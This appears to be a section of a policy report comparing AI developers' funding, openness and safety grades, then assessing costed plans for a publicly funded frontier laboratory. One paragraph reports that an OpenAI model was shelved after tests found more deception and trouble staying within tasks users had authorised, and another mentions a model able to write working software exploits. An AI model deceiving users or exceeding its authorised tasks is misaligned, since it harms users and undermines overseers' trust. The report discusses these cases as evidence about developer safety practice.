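Loan contracts are mostly secret, but model releases are public, and outside groups count developers' papers and grade their safety practices. The table compares six developers on this evidence. The paper counts come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. Each count includes every safety paper with at least one author from the company. The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). A dash marks missing data.

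| Developer | Main source of money | What anyone can download | Documented delay | Safety papers, 2019–26 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shareholders | Weights of smaller models | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | 74 | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | Shareholders | No weights | First Claude held back until March 2023 | 51 | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | Weights of smaller models | – | 107 | 2.01 (C) |
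| DeepSeek | Its founder, and since June 2026 other shareholders | Weights of its main models | – | – | 0.47 (F) |
| Ai2 | Donors and grants | Weights, data and code | Olmo 3 about four months late | – | – |
| Apertus team | Taxpayers | Weights, code and the means to rebuild the data | – | – | – |

### DeepSeek's new shareholders

Liang Wenfeng, who runs a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023. He funded it entirely from his personal wealth until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to Yang, Liu and Osawa's *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (2026). About 20 billion yuan came from Liang himself, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, so outsiders supplied roughly 60%. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) confirmed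 the size of the round from the regulatory filing of a luggage maker that had invested through a subsidiary.

DeepSeek's investment terms leave Liang in control. Most investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. China's state AI fund invested directly and has votes. Investors who can't sell have little power to hurry a company until it needs more money, but DeepSeek needed more within four months. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported that the company had raised its funding target twice and that analysts expected it to list on the stock market soon. On the same day, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) described the deal as close to final, with the money going to training, computing and staff.

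DeepSeek's row in the table mostly describes the company before it had outside investors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, stopped collecting evidence on June 3, twelve days before news of DeepSeek's first funding round. DeepSeek had published its weights but no safety framework (a document setting out which risks a company tests for and what it will do about them), and its grade fell from D to F in about half a year. Having no outside shareholders evidently didn't lead it to publish much about safety.

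### Openness of weights and openness about methods

For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open-weight releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. None came with the description of training data that the definition requires. Mozilla also praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. That model, evidently Apertus, therefore can't be among the sixteen, and neither can Ai2's Olmo. The models people regard as notable and those that are fully open seem to be separate groups.

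The safety index's information-sharing section covers documentation, incident reports and a company's stance on regulation. The index doesn't grade Ai2 or Apertus. Among the other four, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and DeepSeek a D-, which is nearly the reverse of their order by openness of weights. Anthropic keeps its weights private but publishes the instructions it gives its models and a long description of how they should behave, while DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models but explains much less about their risks. A funder who asks for "openness" would have to specify whether that means open weights, published information or both.

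### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models is about four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. On September 1, 2026, the gap was 5 points, which would be two and a half months at the same rate.

Mozilla made its own estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so open models are 4.4 months behind. Open models have been doubling theirs every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified,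 and a small error in either rate would change the date a lot.

The gap also varies by task. When experts graded professional work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 92 rating points, so graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. The gap also widens whenever a closed company releases a better model. Mozilla compared open models with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, but OpenAI has since released its stronger Astra models, so the gap was probably wider for at least part of the autumn.

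Companies make the leading open models. Of the ten models that handled the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, eight had open weights, and seven of those came from China. Donors and taxpayers have paid for the most thoroughly published models, but not for the strongest downloadable ones.

### Time between training and release

Developers rarely publish when they finished training a model. OpenAI did for GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released about seven months later, in March 2023. Anthropic says it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting an AI race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT's success had already started one.

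In 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could find unknown weaknesses in software and write working attacks on them, in some runs for less than $50. The public got access only in June, to Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. Comparisons of release dates therefore reflect the influence of governments as well as funders, much as ITER's timetable depended on the French nuclear regulator.

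OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

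A company that depends on shareholders can shelve a finished model, as OpenAI did. This is consistent with the economic models when failure would cost the owners more than waiting. OpenAI probably lost little by waiting, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, which Mowshowitz thought impressive, and customers disliked several of Anthropic's models at the time. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product for businesses, so OpenAI might have held it back even with no concern for the public. It is unclear how unusual the decision was, because laboratories have no duty to announce the models they drop.

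### The claim that AI companies spend 2% on safety

The most quoted figure for safety spending is based on a count of papers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* says the AI industry invests about 2% of its R&D budget in safety research, while other industries invest 50–90%. It cites an earlier report by the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI*. In that report, 2% is the share of published AI research that is about safety, while 90% is the share of drug companies' R&D money that goes on testing and quality control. The report compares the two figures in a chart and concludes that drug companies "spend 45 times more".

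*The state of global AI safety research*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Many came from universities, and the estimate excludes unpublished company research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which adds data for 2023, again found about 2%. Both used a very broad definition of safety that, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, covered topics such as bias as well as catastrophic risks.

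The newer count of conference papers uses a narrower definition of safety that excludes fairness and general reliability. By that count, safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2% figure is therefore out of date even as a measure of papers, at least for the leading conferences.

The figures for other industries are imprecise too. Drug companies' testing includes clinical trials, which check both whether a drug works and whether it does harm. If an AI laboratory counted every test of whether its models work, its share would probably be well above 2%. The think tank acknowledges that companies usually don't publish such breakdowns. Its report also cites a ratio of $250 of commercial spending on more powerful AI to every $1 of philanthropic spending on safety, but this leaves out the companies' own safety spending.

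Counting a company's publications doesn't reliably show how much it spends on safety. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 studies, ten of them on safety, and publishes five of those ten but only five of the other 90, because the rest are trade secrets. Half of its papers would be about safety, though only a tenth of its studies were. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* classified publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to 2025 and found safety's share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate website that Finke hadn't included. Another objected that laboratories rarely publish the research that makes their best models stronger, so nobody can work out the share from public papers.

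Developers disclose little about their safety spending. When the Future of Life Institute asked about technical safety staff, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers, while Z.ai reported more than ten people. OpenAI also pointed to the OpenAI Foundation's promise to invest at least $1 billion within a year from March 2026, but that money belongs to the charity and some of it is for health. Anthropic could have used its prospectus to tell investors what safety costs, but Mowshowitz reads it as playing down the company's willingness to pay for safety.

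Nobody outside the companies can say whether the true share is above or below 2%.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power. The International Center for Future Generations, citing Fortune, says nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left within about a year of the promise.

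OpenAI's promise of computing for its safety team covered a fixed amount, so it would soon have meant little even if OpenAI had kept it. Suppose the computing secured by July 2023 equalled one year's use, and the team received its share evenly over four years. The team would have had 5% of the computing used in the first year but, if use tripled every year, as OpenAI's spending roughly has, only about 0.2% in the fourth. A donor or ministry that wanted to guarantee safety spending by contract would do better to require a share of current computing, with a right to inspect the records. Nonprofit control wasn't enough to secure the computing, since OpenAI's charity controlled the company throughout this period.

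### What the safety index measures

The Future of Life Institute graded AI developers on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Marks were lowest for plans to keep control of very capable AI, where no developer scored above D+. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, as one would expect from Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race.

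Companies earn part of their score by engaging with the institute. Five of the nine answered its questionnaire, and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also an indicator, as is signing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Some other indicators are benchmark scores. The International Center for Future Generations cites a study that found about half of the usual safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability, so a company with a stronger model may look safer without having done more safety work.

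The index doesn't cover laboratories funded by donors or governments, so it can't be used to judge whether such funding makes laboratories safer. Companies owned by shareholders or a founder scored from 0.33 to 2.66, so knowing that a developer has shareholders tells one little about its safety practices.

### Size and market position

Ai2 and the Apertus team are the most open developers in the table, but their models are the weakest. Publishing Apertus gave away little that customers would have paid for, and criminals could already download a stronger model from DeepSeek. Apertus's small size therefore partly explains both its openness and its low risk.

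It is fairer to compare models of similar strength. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some of their smaller models, so at that size companies behave more like the donor-funded and public teams. However, Ai2 and the Apertus team let outsiders inspect their training data, while the companies keep theirs private. Different funding may explain this, though companies also have more to fear from copyright lawsuits.

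Publishing weights creates extra safety work. Before OpenAI released its open models in 2025, it retrained them on biology and hacking to see how dangerous someone else could make them. OpenAI told the institute that it had not done this for GPT-5.5, because outsiders can't get its weights. A donor who requires a laboratory to publish a frontier model's weights should expect to pay for such tests.

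DeepSeek is a company but publishes its main models, probably partly because it trails the leading developers. In the earlier example, publishing cut a leading model's value from $24 billion to $15 billion. A developer a few months behind might earn only $5 billion from a closed model, because most customers would choose the leader's. If it could earn $4 billion from an open model and gain reputation and new users worth $2 billion, it would publish. Publishing would become less attractive if DeepSeek caught up with the leaders or its new shareholders wanted more revenue before a listing. In August, two months after its first outside money arrived, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, according to Mozilla. Either investor pressure or a chip shortage could explain the increase.

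## Costed proposals for a publicly funded frontier laboratory

No donor or government has paid for a laboratory at the frontier, so there is little to learn from existing developers' records about what one would need. Researchers and think tanks have written plans for one, some with budgets. The budgets are fairly good evidence of what the work would cost, because anyone can check the arithmetic. The plans are weaker evidence of how such a laboratory would behave, because they were written to persuade governments to pay for it.

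### Several projects under one name

Most of these plans are called "CERN for AI". The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, found 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the name, according to a summary in the comments on *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay's author wrote the summary with an AI model. Some people mean a laboratory that builds frontier models, either as a public counterweight to companies or as a joint project of many countries. Others mean an international institute that tests models for safety, or more computing power for Europe.

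A safety institute would be much cheaper, because it could test models that others had trained. Chatham House, a London think tank, has asked whether CERN's example could bring "depoliticized cooperation" to the governance of AI. In March 2024, a group of the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* lists among several rival proposals.

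So far, most of the European money has gone towards computers. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised €20 billion of EU funds for the InvestAI partnership, according to Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025). One critic quoted there wanted the EU to make better use of EuroHPC, which already buys its shared supercomputers, "instead of reinventing the wheel". The EU has since opened its delayed call for AI gigafactories, and now plans seven instead of five (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026)). Training a public model in them would still require assembling a team.

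### What €31.5 billion would buy

The most detailed budget for such a laboratory is in *CERN for AI* (2024), which Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote for the Centre for Future Generations. They put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

| Item | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Networking | Connections inside and between racks | €5 billion |
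| Buildings and cooling | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.5 billion |

The figures mostly add up. The electricity should cost only about €0.9 billion on the stated assumptions, a difference too small to matter. Each GB200 contains two AI chips, so the laboratory would have 400,000 chips, about 17 times as many as JUPITER. Juijn and colleagues chose that number to match what they expected the leading companies to have in 2026. To keep training fast, they would put the chips on no more than five campuses. Governments that each want a share of the building work, as ITER's members did, would find that limit hard to accept.

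The budget also covers only the first generation of equipment. If chips and networking last four years, replacing them with the same amount of equipment costs about €4.5 billion a year.

### Whether the sum still buys parity

A budget of €30–35 billion over three years is €10–12 billion a year, or roughly $12–13 billion if a euro is worth $1.15. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a full year of the European budget, including the money for salaries, would pay for about four months of Anthropic's compute.

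The plan would still pay for a frontier training run. If each of the laboratory's chips does twice the work of one in JUPITER, the whole installation could complete a billion-dollar run in about three weeks, and one of its five campuses could do it in 15 weeks. The plan would fall short on the research behind the run. Excluding salaries, it provides about $10 billion of computing a year, or 40% of the $26 billion a year that Anthropic probably spends on R&D compute. Matching that for three years would cost about €68 billion if Anthropic's spending stopped growing, but its commitments to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year.

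Juijn and colleagues proposed three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, rather than copying the American companies. They accepted that some programmes would fail. In 2025 the International Centre for Future Generations pointed to DeepSeek as evidence that the richest developer need not win. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, it also told the Commission that the laboratory could bring the EU a "multi-trillion euro market share". These aims need different budgets, since €31.5 billion is a lot of money for unusual research but probably too little to win customers from OpenAI.

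Juijn and colleagues reassure readers that the laboratory could rent out its chips if the research failed. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues measured, however, €18 billion of chips and networking would be worth less than €7 billion after three years.

### Who would pay and who would decide

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has about €95 billion for seven years, or €13.6 billion a year. The laboratory would need almost as much each year. Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to take the money from the existing budget, and suggested that member states borrow it together, as they did during the Covid pandemic, or pool it with companies' money. If they borrowed, the laboratory would have to be designed to pay for itself, and would be under pressure to earn money before a repayment date, as an indebted company is. Although the EU would owe the money, not the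 laboratory, politicians who had promised that it would pay for itself would want sales.

*Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory for which the EU, national governments and companies would pay most of the cost in advance. Later income would come from licensing models, renting out spare chips and selling companies partial rights to the results of programmes they funded. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can have public and private members. EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking, was working ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation like CERN would take years to set up. But EuroHPC has struggled to hire. European auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023, and the new laboratory would need 3,000. The Centre for Future Generations thinks the laboratory could avoid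 this problem by not copying EuroHPC's self-imposed hiring rules.

A board of national representatives would set strategy, and a director would run the laboratory day to day. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on training and releasing larger models. Companies could advise but not vote. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members alongside EU countries.

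CAIRNE, a European network of AI laboratories, objects to any private money. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, it attributes CERN's success partly to a treaty that guarantees funding for decades and partly to relying only on public money, which protects decisions from private interests. CERN has since accepted pledges from private donors for its next collider, so the rule is less strict than CAIRNE suggests. Denying companies votes reduces their influence, but a funder can also exert pressure by withholding money, as happened in OpenAI's early years. A laboratory could probably resist such pressure if companies supplied a tenth of its budget, but not if they supplied half.

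### The laboratory that seven countries have launched

On December 2, 2026, seven European countries launched a nonprofit laboratory called EFAI in Paris (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). It seems to be the project that supporters had called the European Frontier AI Initiative. Governments will provide computing time, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

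EFAI's private funding is €160 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute every two days in the third quarter. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article written by AI agents from a French news report, puts its computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, EFAI could keep about 11,400 chips running all year, roughly half as many as JUPITER has, and a single billion-dollar training run would use four years of its allocation. The article also describes research on new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, which suits the budget better than competing to train the largest language model.

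Agreement has also been slow, even on a project as small as EFAI. Von der Leyen called for a European AI research council modelled on CERN in July 2024, almost three years before EFAI is due to start. If the cost of a frontier training run keeps growing at its past rate, it will rise more than tenfold in that time.

### Projects that many countries would share

The European plans would add a laboratory, while other proposals would bring existing ones together. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility for all frontier training runs, with an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could acquire large amounts of computing power.

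In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, also favours pooling. He compares AI development today to a world in which one person has to make each building alone, without enough time or expertise, because the law or distrust keeps people from teaming up. He is "not totally sure" that a CERN for AI is the right overall plan.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies, alongside national regulation, an inspection agency and a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would join partly to get the advanced chips that frontier training requires. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

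*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, an advocate's plan, proposes a laboratory costing at least $15 billion. Most of the money would come from project finance, which is lending to be repaid from the project's own income. States and client firms would agree in advance to license or buy what the laboratory produced. Repaying $15 billion over five years at 6% takes about $3.6 billion a year, so the buyers would have to promise at least that much, plus running costs, to a laboratory that had never trained a model.

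### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. It suggested multi-year contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, which would avoid the yearly votes that helped to end the Super Collider. The commission did not publish a budget, but the share of national output that the Manhattan Project took at its peak would now be over $120 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's average yearly commitments to 2030, so the American government could afford to match any single company if Congress gave the programme the same priority as it gave the atomic bomb.

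It is less clear whether a government needs to fund frontier training. In *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) sort possible futures by who pays for training. They report that some people expect enormous returns if governments coordinate the investment, while others think companies can raise the money themselves. The largest companies have since done so. The better argument for public funding is that a government could pay for things shareholders have little reason to want, such as publication or protection for outsiders.

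Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance of a government-led project. Supposing that somebody in the United States builds an AI by the end of 2035 that speeds up AI research tenfold, they put the chance that the government would both control the AI's development and acquire it at 34% on average, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%.

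Forecast participants thought a consortium of laboratories was the most likely form, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. They gave only 4% to a public laboratory in the strict sense, in which the government does all the work itself. They saw a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control any government-led project, which would probably prevent it from publishing much of its work.

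The forecast is rough. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also gave the participants data on 35 past American technologies. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the notable AI models. Weighting all five categories of technology equally gave a government-led share of 59%, well above the participants' average estimate. Some participants thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to organise a project in time. Discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate.

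### Promises and enforcement

| Plan | Release | Openness | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Safety standards that tighten as models improve | Open weights until they become too dangerous | Votes of member governments |
| EFAI | Research begins in 2027 | Open research | Nonprofit status |
| Future of Life Institute | One facility, so no rival to beat | Models shared under inspectors' supervision | Limits on chip imports |
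| Belfield's allied partnership | Secure development and use | Benefits widely shared | Access to chips |
| US commission | As fast as possible | – | Government contracts |

The Centre for Future Generations has the most specific policy on publication. Its proposed laboratory would at first publish its models for anyone to use. If a model was too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to vetted companies in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models in-house and sell access to them. The think tank expects these sales to bring in more than the research costs. The laboratory would therefore earn more from models it had judged dangerous, which would give it a reason to develop such models and to exaggerate the danger. An outside body with no share in the income would be a better judge of how dangerous a model is.

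Secrecy would also require protection against theft. Juijn and colleagues would guard sensitive work to the third or fourth of RAND's five security levels, enough to stop criminal groups and, at the fourth level, most routine operations by the best state hackers. Neither level would reliably stop a top-priority attack by a major power, and a frontier model might attract one. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* argues that the same threat calls for government involvement, because Silicon Valley has little experience of counterespionage. But Soviet spies stole the bomb's design from the Manhattan Project despite the army's protection.

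The Centre for Future Generations proposes reserving at least 25% of computing and staff spending for foundational safety research, such as understanding what happens inside models. On a budget of €31.5 billion, that could be up to €2.6 billion a year. The sum would grow with the laboratory, unlike the computing that OpenAI promised its safety team.

The member governments would have to enforce these commitments, and their strongest threat would be to stop paying. CERN's members gave up most of that power. A laboratory with equally secure funding would be under less pressure to hurry, but its funders could do less if it broke a promise. One compromise would be to guarantee total funding for several years and let an independent auditor block spending on new training runs whenever the laboratory spent less than the agreed share on safety.

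### Objections to building one at all

The essay on LessWrong predicts that a new European laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leaders unless the leaders paused. The gap might be smaller, since the best open-weight models are about four months behind, though DeepSeek has needed billions of dollars to stay that close. A gap would defeat a plan to win market share, but scientists who wanted full access to a strong model could do useful work with one a few months old.

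If the laboratory caught up, it would add a competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 0.5, a μ of 2 and no team knowing anyone's capability, going from five teams to six raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 33%. Merging two of the five teams lowers it to zero. The model assumes that every team has the same chance of being highly capable, so a laboratory that was always behind would add much less danger. The objections that the laboratory would lag and that it would speed up the race therefore can't both apply in full.

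Merging the leading laboratories would reduce the race between them but concentrate power. Whoever controlled a single facility for all frontier training would decide who could use the most capable AI, and nobody could turn to a competitor. Supporters of a shared project reply that a few chief executives already have much of this power, and that governments would at least answer to voters. That argument is stronger for a project governed by a board of many democracies than for an American project under military control. A separate European laboratory would spread power more widely but add another competitor to the race.

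The essay's main objection is that all these plans distract from regulation. Its author thinks AI safety needs enforcement and political will more than further research, and wants an international agreement on limits that no developer may cross, followed by an inspection agency. The Future of Life Institute and Belfield would answer that a shared project can come with inspections, since both propose the two together. But diplomats have limited time, and a treaty on limits does not require governments to agree on who owns the chips. The objection is weaker against EFAI, which is small enough for research ministries to run. The author would support a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies, but doesn't expect this to happen, because even Mistral, which is generations behind, would resist joining.
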